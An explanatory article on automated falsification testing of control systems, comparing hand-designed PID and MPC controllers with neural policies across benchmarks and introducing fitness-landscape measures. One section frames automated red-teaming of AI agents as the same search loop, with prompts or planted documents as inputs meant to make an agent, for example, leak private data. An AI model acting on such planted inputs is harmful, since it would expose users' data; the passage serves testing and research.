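# Why automated search for failures can be harder against neural policies than against hand-designed controllers

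## How a program searches for failures

Falsification is the automated search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Engineers use it to test the software that controls cars, aircraft and chemical plants, mostly in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. A program proposes an input, runs the simulation, scores how close the run came to a violation, and uses the score to choose the next input. If it finds a violation, the engineers can replay that run and fix the fault.

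The method was developed for controllers that engineers wrote by hand. Many newer controllers are neural networks, and for some of these the search finds no failures. It is unsettled whether neural networks are generally harder to test this way. If they are, a search that finds no failures in a network should be less reassuring.

### The system under test

Adaptive cruise control is one example, taken from the benchmark of nine industrial systems in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu et al., 2022). A car following another car should hold the speed its driver has set, as long as the gap between them stays above a safe distance. The physical part of the system, here the two cars, is the plant. The controller is the software that takes in the plant's current state and issues a command, here an acceleration. The command changes the state, the new state goes back to the controller,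 and this cycle, called a closed loop, repeats until the run ends.

The only outside input to the loop is the lead car's acceleration, which the tester chooses for every moment of a 50-second run. No program can search over every possible acceleration curve, so testers usually divide the run into segments and hold the acceleration constant within each. A test input is then a list of numbers, one per segment.

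A hand-designed controller is a control rule written by engineers. The most common kind is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes its command from the error e, the gap between where the system is and where it should be:

u = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of past errors) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

The engineer picks the three constants. Model predictive control is more elaborate. In the cruise-control benchmark, it uses a linear model of both cars to predict their motion over a short horizon, then picks the acceleration with the best predicted result. With either controller, an engineer can read the rule and roughly explain why the car braked.

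A neural policy is a trained neural network that maps what a system observes to what it does. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes its logic as learned rather than coded. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For cruise control, Song and colleagues used a reward that falls when the network breaks the safe distance and rises when it keeps close to the target speed. Training adjusts the network until the reward stops improving. This does not guarantee good behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

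The network takes the same place in the control loop as the controller it replaces, so a tester can swap one for the other without changing the plant, the requirement or the search. This makes it possible to compare the two.

### Scoring a run

A falsification tool needs the requirement in a form that a computer can check against a recorded run. The standard language for this is signal temporal logic, which expresses statements about how quantities behave over time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, give a small example. The requirement is that a quantity a stays below 1.0 for one second:

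□[0,1] (a < 1.0)

The box means "always", and the bracket gives the time window in seconds. Suppose the simulation recorded two values, a = 0.5 at the start and a = 1.2 at the end. The margin at the first point is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. At the second it is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Since the requirement has to hold at every moment, the worst moment decides, and the score of the run is the minimum over time:

min(0.5, −0.2) = −0.2

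This number, the robustness score, measures how far a run was from violating the requirement. A negative value means a violation. If the final value of a had been 0.9, the score would have been min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.1, a narrow pass.

The robustness score ranks passing runs by how close they came to failing. A yes-or-no check gives the same answer for a run that peaked at 0.9 and one that peaked at 0.5, but their robustness scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so a search can concentrate on inputs like those that produced the first run. Longer requirements are scored by combining minimums and maximums: "always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and two conditions joined by "and" take the lower of their two scores.

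The score can be a poor guide because it is often not smooth and because variables with large magnitudes can dominate it, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). If a requirement mentions both engine speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute, and road speed, in tens, one can mask the other.

### The loop, step by step

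With a simulator and a score, the basic procedure is short.

1. Pick a first input signal, usually at random within the allowed range.
2. Simulate the closed loop with that input and record the run.
3. Compute the robustness score.
4. If the score is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise propose another input and go back to step 2, unless the budget is spent.

The budget is the number of simulations the search may use. Song and colleagues allowed 300. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between falsification tools, allowed 1,500 in 2026. Some testers set a time limit instead, which allows fewer tests of neural policies because they take longer to run. Shi and colleagues cite a set of network controllers that took 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Because most searches involve chance, testers repeat them and report the falsification rate, the share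 of searches that found a violation within the budget.

The methods differ mainly in step 5. The baseline is uniform random testing, which ignores all earlier scores and draws each input afresh. Guided search uses the scores, and four optimisers come up again and again:

- Simulated annealing changes the current input a little and keeps the change if the score falls. It sometimes keeps a change for the worse too, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in score and T is a "temperature" that falls over time.
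- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the ones that scored lowest.
- Nelder-Mead keeps a small cluster of inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst with a new point on the far side of the others.
- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tests next where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain.

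Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input so that the search can escape dead ends, where every small change worsens the score but a real violation lies elsewhere. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts an input that raises the score by 0.1, where higher is worse, about 37 percent of the time. Once the temperature has dropped to 0.02, it accepts such an input less than 1 percent of the time, and the search has in effect settled.

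All four rely on earlier scores to give some information about where the failures are. If the scores are flat, jagged or misleading, using them to guide the search helps little.

When they do carry information, the gain can be large. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) records that uniform random testing found no violation in any of its ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. CRLFal, a tool that trains a second network to produce the inputs, found a violation in all ten of its runs, using about 31 simulations on average.

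Another entrant, GLLMPro, succeeded in all ten with a single simulation each. It gives a language model the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores so far, and asks it for candidate inputs. Presumably the model tried full throttle and no brake. Random sampling almost never produces that combination in segment after segment, so the failure region (the set of inputs on which the system fails) is too small for it to find easily, although the region is obvious to anyone who has driven a car.

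### The same loop around an AI agent

The input in these five steps doesn't have to be a list of numbers. In automated red-teaming, a program, often a language model, searches for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. This search follows the same five steps.

| Part of the loop | Cruise control | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Rule or network that sets the acceleration | Language model that chooses the next action |
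| Plant | The two cars | The files, websites and tools the agent acts on |
| Outside input | Acceleration of the lead car | A prompt, a planted document or a whole simulated environment |
| Requirement | Never come closer than the safe distance | For example, never send private data to a stranger |
| Score | Robustness of the recorded run | A judge's rating of the transcript |
| Budget | Simulations | Queries or complete agent runs |

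Some work on physical systems also uses a whole environment as the test input. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, by Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, argues that a tester cannot directly choose the stream of observations for a car with rich sensors, because what the sensors pick up depends on where the car has already driven. Their tester instead describes a scene and lets the simulator generate the observations. What a web-browsing agent sees also depends on its earlier actions, since the third page it loads depends on what it clicked on the first two.

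The analogy is weaker at step 5, because a small change is much harder to define for a paragraph than for a steam flow. Elimelech and colleagues note that most of the usual optimisers assume continuous inputs and do not natively handle discrete ones, though evolutionary algorithms can. One way round this is to have a language model propose the tests, as GLLMPro does for cars.

The way runs are scored changes more. A fixed formula computes a robustness score from the recorded run, whereas a judge, whether a person or another model, gives an opinion and may pass a bad run or fail a good one. If the judge only answers pass or fail, the score also doesn't show which passing runs came closest to failing, so the search can't use it to move toward a failure.

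### When the search finds nothing

A search gives a null result when it uses its whole budget and finds no failure. The output is the same whether no failure exists among the inputs the search could have tried or one exists and the search missed it.

A steam condenser shows how easily the second reading can be right. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) used a recurrent neural network (one with internal memory) to control a simulated condenser. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, so the best possible score was 0.25, in the middle of the band. The tester could vary the incoming steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01. They ran uniform random testing 50 times and simulated annealing 50 times, with about 600 simulations per run, and neither method found a violation. The lowest scores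 averaged 0.084 for random testing and 0.050 for simulated annealing, so the system appeared to have some margin.

Then they added a local search that uses gradients. It uses linear approximations of the whole loop, which the modelling software can supply, to work out how to change the input signal to lower the score. With the same controller and requirement, both methods then found a violation in all 50 runs, using fewer than 90 simulations on average.

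The condenser later became an ARCH-COMP problem. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) lists two gradient-based tools that found a violation of its requirement in all 50 runs, and a third, which fed it pulses of steam, that found one in 48 of 50. Four other tools never found one. When the organisers made everyone use the same input format, twenty equal segments with a constant flow in each, no tool succeeded. Perhaps no input in that format violates the requirement, or perhaps nobody has found one yet. In the 2026 edition, no tool that tried the condenser found a violation in either format, so that report alone would not show that a 2018 method had found one every time.

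These violations are tiny, averaging a little under 0.002 in a pressure band half a unit wide. When Ernst and colleagues re-ran the competitors' inputs to check them, they allowed a tolerance of 0.05 on this problem because numerical results differ between software versions. A plant engineer might reasonably ignore violations this small. But that is an objection to where the requirement set its limit, and the first two searches returned no violations of any size.

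Other systems show similar results to the condenser. Song and colleagues compared four search algorithms and found that each one found no violations on at least one system where another found some. On one neural controller for fuel injection, Nelder-Mead found a violation in 30 of 30 runs, after about seven simulations on average, while simulated annealing found none in 30 runs of up to 300 simulations. Repeating a search changes the random draws but not the method's blind spots, so it helps less than one might hope.

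Corso and colleagues observe that formal verification, which can prove that no failure exists, works on small networks but generally not on ones with millions of parameters. Black-box testing could need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples to establish the same thing. When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on the search's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a failure of a given kind if one exists. For simulated annealing on the condenser, that probability was close to zero, but nobody could have known this from the 50 empty runs alone.

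## What happens when both kinds of controller are tested on the same system

The main direct comparison of hand-designed controllers and neural policies is a 2022 study by Song and colleagues. They took nine industrial systems that came with a hand-designed controller, trained one to four neural policies for each, and ran the same searches against all 32 controllers. The searches found violations in eight of the nine hand-designed controllers but in only 11 of the 23 neural policies.

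That could mean the networks were safer, or that the searches were worse at finding their failures. The results don't show which, and later studies have only partly answered the question.

### Nine systems, 32 controllers

Every system in the benchmark is a model in Simulink, a simulation environment common in the car and aerospace industries. Five of the hand-designed controllers use model predictive control (MPC), and the other four are PID controllers or close relatives. Song and colleagues trained the neural policies with five reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C), which differ in how they update the network after each round of trial and error. Song and colleagues tried various settings and reward functions and kept the best networks.

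Each system had one hard safety requirement, a limit it must never break. In the chemical reactor, for example, the controlled quantity had to stay within 0.5 of its target from second 25 to second 30. Song and colleagues searched for violations using Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES in the tool Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart) in the tool S-TaLiRo. They ran each of the four methods 30 times on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per run, for a total of 120 runs per controller.

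The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which the most successful of the four methods found a violation.

| System | Hand-designed controller | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | MPC: 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Steam condenser | PID: 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, A2C 0 |
| Water tank | PID: 30 | DDPG 0, TD3 0 |
| Wind turbine | PID with lookup table: 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0 |
| Lane keeping | MPC: 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30, SAC 30 |
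| Fuel control | PI with feed-forward: 11 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30 |
| Cruise control | MPC: 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Rocket landing | MPC: 20 | DDPG 30 |
| Automatic parking | MPC: 0 | DDPG 30, TD3 30 |

In the chemical reactor, every search method found a failure in the hand-designed controller in at least 28 of 30 runs, after 36 to 57 simulations on average, but none found a failure in any of the three networks. In the condenser, the PID controller failed on the first simulation in all 120 searches, while the three networks never failed.

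The result was reversed for automatic parking. None of the 120 searches found a failure in the hand-designed controller, while both networks failed on the first simulation every time. The rocket-landing network also failed immediately, but with every search method, at least a third of the runs found no failure in the hand-designed controller.

In lane keeping and fuel control, the outcome depended on the training algorithm. No method made the DDPG network for lane keeping fail, but each method made the PPO, A2C and SAC networks fail in at least 28 of 30 runs. This gap is as large as any between a network and a hand-designed controller, so "neural policy" is a rather loose category to generalise about.

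The count of 12 unbroken networks out of 23 also overstates the strength of the pattern, because ten of the 12 come from four systems: the reactor, the condenser, the water tank and the wind turbine. Networks trained for the same system and judged by the same requirement often get the same result, so the benchmark is closer to nine observations than to 23. Results on four of the nine systems clearly favour the networks, two favour the hand-designed controller, and three are mixed.

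### Safer controllers or missed failures

Song and colleagues offer both explanations on *RQ2*, the web page where they comment on the results system by system. They take the searches that found no failures in the reactor as partial evidence that the networks perform well. They also suggest that networks produce behaviour with more local minima (where a search can get stuck) and non-differentiable points, which would make the search harder. They did not measure how common such points were for either kind of controller.

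For some systems there is a physical reason to believe the networks were safer. The PID controllers for the condenser and the water tank oscillate, and a brief overshoot takes the system past its limit. Song and colleagues saw no such overshoot from the networks. In the reactor, where the safety requirement depends on the maximum error, the hand-designed controller did poorly on that measure despite a small average error, while the TD3 network did well on it.

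The wind turbine results are harder to interpret. Before the guided searches, Song and colleagues ran 100 random simulations per controller and counted how often each met its safety requirement. They rated the turbine's neural policies worse than its hand-designed controller on this measure, so some of the random runs must have violated the requirement. Yet 240 guided searches, 120 for each of two networks, found no violations. Song and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two experiments may have used different networks or checked the requirement differently, but as reported, the failed searches are hard to take as evidence of safety.

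For fuel control, the two search tools led to opposite conclusions about which kind of controller was easier to break. With S-TaLiRo, both methods broke the hand-designed controller in about a third of runs and never broke any of the three networks. With Breach, neither method broke the hand-designed controller, but Nelder-Mead broke two of the networks in 30 of 30 runs.

The gap between the two kinds of controller also depends on the search method. SOAR and Nelder-Mead each broke seven of the nine hand-designed controllers, but SOAR broke six of the 23 networks and Nelder-Mead broke 11. Neither SOAR nor the three other methods broke any network outside those 11, which is mild evidence that the remaining 12 either are safe or have failures that this whole family of searches can't find.

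For some controllers, the searches also almost never found a failure. Only two of the 120 searches made the DDPG network for cruise control fail. If a method succeeds once in 30 runs on average, another 30 runs will miss the failure about 36 percent of the time.

A second experiment in the same benchmark produced more of these near misses. Song and colleagues built 16 hybrids for four of the systems, each combining a hand-designed controller with a network. Some averaged the two commands, some switched between the controllers at random, and some switched according to the situation. Eight of the 16 survived every search. In the reactor, one of 120 searches broke the averaging hybrid. CMA-ES broke the situation-dependent hybrid once in 30 runs, on simulation 292 of a possible 300, so it would have found no failure with a budget of 290.

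The comparison also favored the networks, which were the best of many attempts, while the hand-designed controllers were the ones that came with the models, some of them as toolbox examples. An engineer who had tuned the reactor's controller to the requirement might well have closed some of the gap. Song and colleagues also write that they searched only controllers that had passed the random simulations, but they searched the condenser's PID controller even though it had failed them. The sample therefore mixes controllers that almost any test would break with controllers whose failures take a real search to find.

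### A tighter limit on the condenser

A follow-up study, *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), helps clarify the condenser results. It tested three of the benchmark's systems against eight requirements from the ARCH competition, using simulated annealing in S-TaLiRo, again with 30 runs of up to 300 simulations.

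Song and colleagues had allowed the condenser's pressure to stray 0.5 either side of its target. Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. This time the search did find failures in the networks:

| Condenser controller | Runs with a violation, of 30 |
|---|---|
| PID | 30 |
| A2C network | 29 |
| DDPG network | 26 |
| TD3 network | 25 |
| PPO network | 24 |

Simulated annealing can therefore make a neural policy fail on this plant. That makes it more plausible that the earlier searches found no failures because the networks did keep within the wider band. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 2022 results include no TD3 network for the condenser, so the networks may have differed. Simulated annealing also doesn't work on every network. With the same pressure band, it missed the failures of Yaghoubi and Fainekos's recurrent network until they added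 gradients.

Across all eight requirements, Yusuf and Gaaloul found violations in an average of 26.25 of 30 runs for the hand-designed controllers and 18.25 for the DDPG networks. They write that the search found violations of seven requirements with hand-designed controllers and five with networks, but a table in the same paper gives eight and six. By either count, the search succeeded more often against the hand-designed controllers, which agrees with the 2022 result.

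The paper concludes that the tool is less effective on networks. But a safer controller would also produce a lower falsification rate, and the paper includes no test that could distinguish the two explanations. It also argues that the comparison is about the models and not the tool, since the same tool tested both versions. However, that comparison is fair only if the tool is about equally good at finding failures in each controller, and in the 2022 fuel-control results it plainly wasn't.

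Replacing the controller can change more than the control rule. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, examined 31 controllers of each kind. They found that blocks that enforce constraints, such as a cap on a motor's current, largely disappear from the neural versions, because the designers rely on training to teach the network those limits. If a network then fails where the hand-designed controller did not, the cause may be a missing limiter, which an engineer could put back.

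### Simpler controllers can fail in more persistent ways

Other work supports the idea that some networks really are safer. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) compared deep networks with much simpler controllers on two standard problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The simple controllers were short formulas and networks with 10 or 25 neurons.

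One formula, from earlier work by other researchers, sets the pendulum's torque from its angle θ and its angular speed ω:

torque = −7.08·sin θ − (13.39·sin θ + 3.12·ω)/cos θ + 0.27

In the simulator used for training, this formula does about as well as the deep network. Its average total reward is −150 and the network's is −149, where 0 is perfect. Cyranka and colleagues then changed the numerical method the simulator uses to move from one time step to the next, but kept the underlying physics the same. The formula's average dropped to −703, while the network's was −138.

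To find out why, they used CMA-ES to search for starting positions that led to the worst results. The targets were persistent solutions, which are runs that stay away from the target state for the whole episode. When the search found a candidate, a second program tried to prove that it existed, using interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number so that rounding errors can't create a false result. For the formulas, they proved that the pendulum can settle into an endless cycle and never come to rest upright. They found no stable cycle of this kind for the deep network on the pendulum.

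Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers admit more persistent bad solutions. Their cart-pole results fit this conclusion less well. With one of the update rules and a halved time step, the worst runs they found had accumulated penalties of about 396,000 for the deep network, 798,000 for the 25-neuron network and 11,000 for the formula.

This is only indirect evidence about hand-designed controllers, because a program produced most of the formulas by fitting them to the deep network's behaviour and then tuning them. An engineer would normally start from a model of the plant. Still, the study makes it plausible that a simple control rule can have large failure regions that a network trained on the same task lacks. If so, some of the difference in the 2022 benchmark would be a real difference in safety.

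### Driving studies

The best-known failure searches in self-driving research have mostly targeted either rule-based or learned planners. The field seems well suited to a paired test, since both kinds of planner have to avoid the same collisions.

*AdvSim* (2021) came closest to testing both kinds of controller on the same system. It used Bayesian optimisation to change the path of one nearby vehicle in recorded traffic, and attacked four driving systems this way. None of the four was purely rule-based, but one, PLT, chose its path using learned weights on hand-crafted safety costs. The search raised PLT's collision rate from 12.1 to 31.6 percent, and that of NMP, which learned its costs directly from sensor data, from 14.5 to 42.2 percent. The researchers attribute PLT's better result to its combination of learned and hand-crafted costs.

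The least hand-designed system, a network that imitated human driving, seemed the hardest to attack. Its collision rate rose only from 20.4 to 25.2 percent. However, the researchers also replayed the scenes they had found for each system on the other three. Scenes found by attacking a system called P3 made the imitation network collide 26.4 percent of the time, more than the scenes found by attacking the network itself, so the direct search had evidently missed some collisions. The margin is small, and the search also rewarded harsh braking and plans unlike a human's, so it wasn't aimed only at collisions. Even so, the falsification benchmark lacks this kind of evidence.

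A year later, in *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) attacked two networks trained to imitate an expert driver. They found that existing black-box searches struggled to cause collisions reliably. Their own method, which used gradients from a simple model of how vehicles move, had a 20 percent higher success rate. The search never attacked the study's rule-based driver. Instead, they kept the scenes in which that driver could find a safe path and used its driving there to train a network further. Because they dropped the scenes it couldn't solve, the remaining scenes can't show which driver was harder to break.

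*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) describes a search that exposed a design flaw in a rule-based planner. As Hanselmann and colleagues point out, that search computed its gradients through a stand-in for the planner, while theirs targeted the actual driving agent. Because both the searches and their targets differ, we would learn little about the two kinds of controller by comparing success rates.

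Newer studies do put both kinds of planner through the same tests, but with shared sets of scenes instead of a search against each planner. Their results depend heavily on the scenes:

- In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025), rule-based planners scored poorly on malicious collision scenes, which the researchers put down to situations outside the planners' predefined rules.
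- The benchmark *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-based surrounding traffic with more realistic learned traffic. Rule-based planners then scored worse than before, and learned planners scored better.
- Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, created dangerous scenes by planning the attack against a car that had not yet reacted. Learned planners failed more often on these than on the unedited scenes.

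Testing planners on a shared set of scenes can show which one fails more often on those scenes, but not which one's failures are harder to find, because nobody adapted the scenes to each planner's weaknesses. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaces learned planners with complete textbook ones. It would be useful to run the same adaptive search before and after such a swap and compare how hard the failures are to find.

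### How to tell the two explanations apart

Exhaustive checking is the most decisive method. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes testing, which runs a system on sampled inputs, from model checking, which attempts to check every possible behaviour against a requirement. If a model checker proved that the reactor's networks can't violate their limit, the searches found no violations because there were none to find, whereas if it found a violation, the searches must have missed it.

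Proofs about neural policies commonly use reachability analysis, which computes bounds on all the states a system could enter. Corso and colleagues observed that this generally fails for large networks, and Cyranka and colleagues ran into the same difficulty because their intervals widened with every step of the simulation. On the cart-pole problem, they could prove the penalties for the formulas but not for the deep network, which was too wide and whose episodes were too long. So proof is currently hardest for the networks, even though a search that finds no failures leaves the most doubt about them. It is easiest for the simple controllers, in which searches already find plenty of failures.

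A much larger simulation budget is easier to arrange, but while a single new violation could prove that the earlier searches had missed something, finding none would not prove that none exist. Three hundred simulations is not many, and the hybrid that failed on simulation 292 suggests that some of the searches that found no violations would find one with a budget of several thousand. If they still found none, the strength of that evidence would depend on how likely the search was to detect a violation if one existed.

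Replaying inputs would take less computation than either. All the controllers for the reactor accept the same kind of input signal, so an engineer could run every signal that broke the hand-designed controller on each of the three networks, using at most 120 simulations per network. If one of those signals broke a network, the 120 searches against that network had missed a failure. If none did, the networks would be safe on the signals known to break the hand-designed controller, but they could still fail on others.

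## Measuring the shape of a search problem

Song and colleagues suspected that neural networks give a search more local minima to get stuck in, but they didn't measure this. Biologists and computer scientists have developed methods that could measure it. These methods treat a search problem as a landscape, in which every possible input is a location and its score is the height, and use a few statistics to describe how flat, jagged or misleading the landscape is.

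### What makes up a landscape

A fitness landscape has three parts: the set S of inputs the tester could try, the function f that scores each input, and a rule N that defines which inputs are neighbours. In the cruise-control example, S contains every list of accelerations for the lead car, f is the robustness score, and two lists might be neighbours under N if they differ slightly in one segment.

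The neighbourhood rule describes how a search moves, so it depends on the tester's choices as well as on the system. If simulated annealing takes bigger steps, the same inputs still cause failures, but the landscape changes. To compare two controllers fairly, the tester has to keep the inputs and the neighbourhood rule the same, so that only the scores differ.

An artificial example is small enough to work out exactly. Imagine a system with 20 on-off settings that fails only when all 20 are on. Each input is a string of 20 ones and zeros, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one position. The search tries to raise the score, as is usual in work on landscapes, whereas with a robustness score it would try to lower it. Here are three ways to score the same system:

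- Counting ones: the score is the number of ones, so the failure scores 20.
- Single rewarded string: the failure scores 1 and every other string scores 0.
- Trap: the score is the number of zeros, except that the failure scores 21.

A very simple guided search flips one random position at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. Suppose it starts from a string with ten ones. When the score counts ones, the search reaches the failure after about 59 tests on average. When only a single string is rewarded, it moves at random and needs about a million. In the trap, it climbs steadily to the string of all zeros, the farthest point from the failure, and stays there. Uniform random testing needs about a million tests on average in all three cases, so it does far worse than the guided search on the first landscape but better on the trap.

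### Autocorrelation and correlation length

The most common measure of ruggedness comes from Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*. It uses a random walk, which starts at a random input and keeps moving to a random neighbour, whatever the score. (This is what simulated annealing would do at an infinite temperature.) If the scores along the walk are f₁, f₂, … and their mean is m, the autocorrelation at a distance of s steps is

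r(s) = Σ (fₜ − m)(fₜ₊ₛ − m) / Σ (fₜ − m)²

A value near 1 means scores s steps apart are similar, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Researchers usually report r(1), the lag-1 autocorrelation, which compares the scores of neighbouring points.

It is easy to work out for counting ones. From a string with k ones, the next flip adds a one with probability (20 − k)/20 and removes one with probability k/20. The expected new score is therefore

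k + (20 − k)/20 − k/20 = 0.9k + 1

The average score over all strings is 10, and under this formula the expected score moves a tenth of the way back to 10 at each step. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, and the autocorrelation at lag s is 0.9ˢ.

When the autocorrelation decays exponentially like this, the correlation length, τ = −1/ln r(1), summarises it. This is roughly the number of steps after which the starting score is a poor predictor of the current one. For counting ones, it is about 9.5 steps.

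Weinberger tested the idea on artificial landscapes of 96-bit strings in which each bit's contribution to the score depends on k other bits. A larger k makes the landscape more rugged. For k of 2, 8 and 48, the theory predicted correlation lengths of 31, 11 and 1.4 steps, and Weinberger measured 25, 11 and 1.4 on random walks. Stadler's *Landscapes and Their Correlation Functions* shows that in elementary landscapes, a class that includes scoring a string by its number of ones, the correlation between neighbours and the geometry of the space determine the correlation at every other distance.

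The trap also has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, because for all but one string in a million, its score falls steadily as the number of ones rises. When only a single string is rewarded, the autocorrelation is undefined on a typical walk, because every score is 0 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### Neutrality and information content

Autocorrelation says little about plateaus, so researchers measure those separately. Neutrality is the share of steps in a random walk that leave the score unchanged:

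ν = (number of steps with |fₜ₊₁ − fₜ| ≤ ε) / (number of steps)

The tolerance ε lets the tester ignore tiny score changes, such as those caused by rounding errors in a simulator. With ε at 0, neutrality is 0 for counting ones and for the trap, since every flip changes the score. For the single rewarded string, neutrality is 1 on almost every walk.

Information content, from Vassilev, Fogarty and Miller (2000), in *Information Characteristics and the Structure of Landscapes*, measures how varied the ups and downs are. The tester first labels every step of the walk as up, down or flat, again with a tolerance ε, and then looks at each pair of consecutive labels. Six kinds of pair have two different labels (up-down, up-flat and so on). If P is the share of all pairs that belong to one of these kinds, the information content is

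H(ε) = −Σ P·log₆ P

where the sum runs over the six kinds. The base of the logarithm is 6 so that H reaches its maximum of 1 when all six are equally common.

Counting ones has no flat steps, so only up-down and down-up can occur. Each makes up 26.25 percent of pairs on average, which gives

H(0) = −2 × 0.2625 × log₆ 0.2625 ≈ 0.39

If the tester raises ε to 1, every step counts as flat and H falls to 0. *A Study of Fitness Landscapes for Neuroevolution* (Rodrigues, Silva and Vanneschi, 2020) calls the smallest tolerance at which this happens the information stability, which indicates the size of the largest jump between neighbours on the walk.

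### Fitness distance correlation

None of these measures can tell the trap from counting ones, because none of them uses the location of the failure. Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, introduced one that does. The tester takes a sample of inputs, records each one's score f and its distance d to the nearest known solution (here, the nearest failure), and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two:

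FDC = covariance(f, d) / (σ_f·σ_d)

where σ_f and σ_d are the standard deviations of the scores and the distances.

For counting ones, the score rises by exactly 1 with each step towards the failure, so the correlation is −1. In the trap, the correlation is +1 to four decimal places because points with higher scores are almost always further from the failure. The signs are reversed for a robustness score.

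| | Counting ones | Single rewarded string | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.90 | Undefined on a typical walk | 0.90 |
| Correlation length | 9.5 steps | Undefined on a typical walk | 9.5 steps |
| Neutrality | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information content | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Fitness distance correlation | −1.00 | About 0 | +1.00 |
| Tests needed by the simple guided search | 59 | About a million | Never succeeds |

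Fitness distance correlation separates all three columns, but it can't distinguish every pair of landscapes. If every string except the failure had its own random score, the correlation would again be about 0, although that landscape is as jagged as possible and the landscape with a single rewarded string is flat. The tester would need to measure neutrality to tell them apart. This matters in practice because a larger step size might help a search cross a small plateau but would not help if the scores were random.

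### Why one measure is not enough

The same thing happens in real problems. *Simulated Annealing Applied to Test Generation* (Waeselynck, Thevenod-Fosse and Abdellatif-Kaddour) uses a warm-up exercise, finding one particular date among 401,865, to test 24 combinations of a score and a neighbourhood rule. With one of the scores, all six neighbourhood rules gave a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.99, yet the share of simulated annealing runs that found the date ranged from 3.7 to 60.8 percent.

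Part of the explanation was the landscape's diameter, the largest number of steps that can separate two inputs. In the two worst cases it was 6,700 and 13,400 steps, while each search could run only 2,000 tests. Waeselynck and colleagues rejected every landscape with a low autocorrelation or too large a diameter, and the 14 they rejected were the 14 with the lowest success rates. The two measures were good at identifying the worst landscapes but much less good at ranking the rest.

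*Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (Iman, Wei and Ahn, 2026) compared five ways of encoding which fingers a pianist should use for each note. All five landscapes were smooth, with lag-1 autocorrelations above 0.90, but they differed greatly in neutrality, or flatness. When the searches worked on one piece of music at a time, more neutrality tended to hurt a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best so far, but strongly helped CMA-ES. So even with a correct measurement of neutrality, a tester can't tell how hard a problem is without specifying which search will be used.

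There is no agreed pass mark for these numbers either. Rodrigues and colleagues treated an autocorrelation above 0.15 as a sign of a smooth landscape, while Waeselynck and colleagues thought 0.52 was low enough to justify redesigning the score. (The two groups used different kinds of walk, which accounts for some of the gap.)

### Plateaus in software testing

The largest body of measurements comes from ordinary software testing. A program branches where it does one thing if a condition is true and another if it is false, and test generators search for inputs that produce each outcome. If the condition is x = 42, the generator can score each input by its distance from the target, |x − 42|, and follow decreasing scores to the answer. A yes-or-no flag allows only two scores, so the search can't measure how close a test came.

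In *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020) measured the landscapes of 331 Java classes, which are self-contained pieces of a program. They took 30 random walks of 1,000 steps on each class, changing the test slightly at every step, and recorded the score for every branch. They also ran a guided search 30 times, for a minute each time, to see which branches it could reach.

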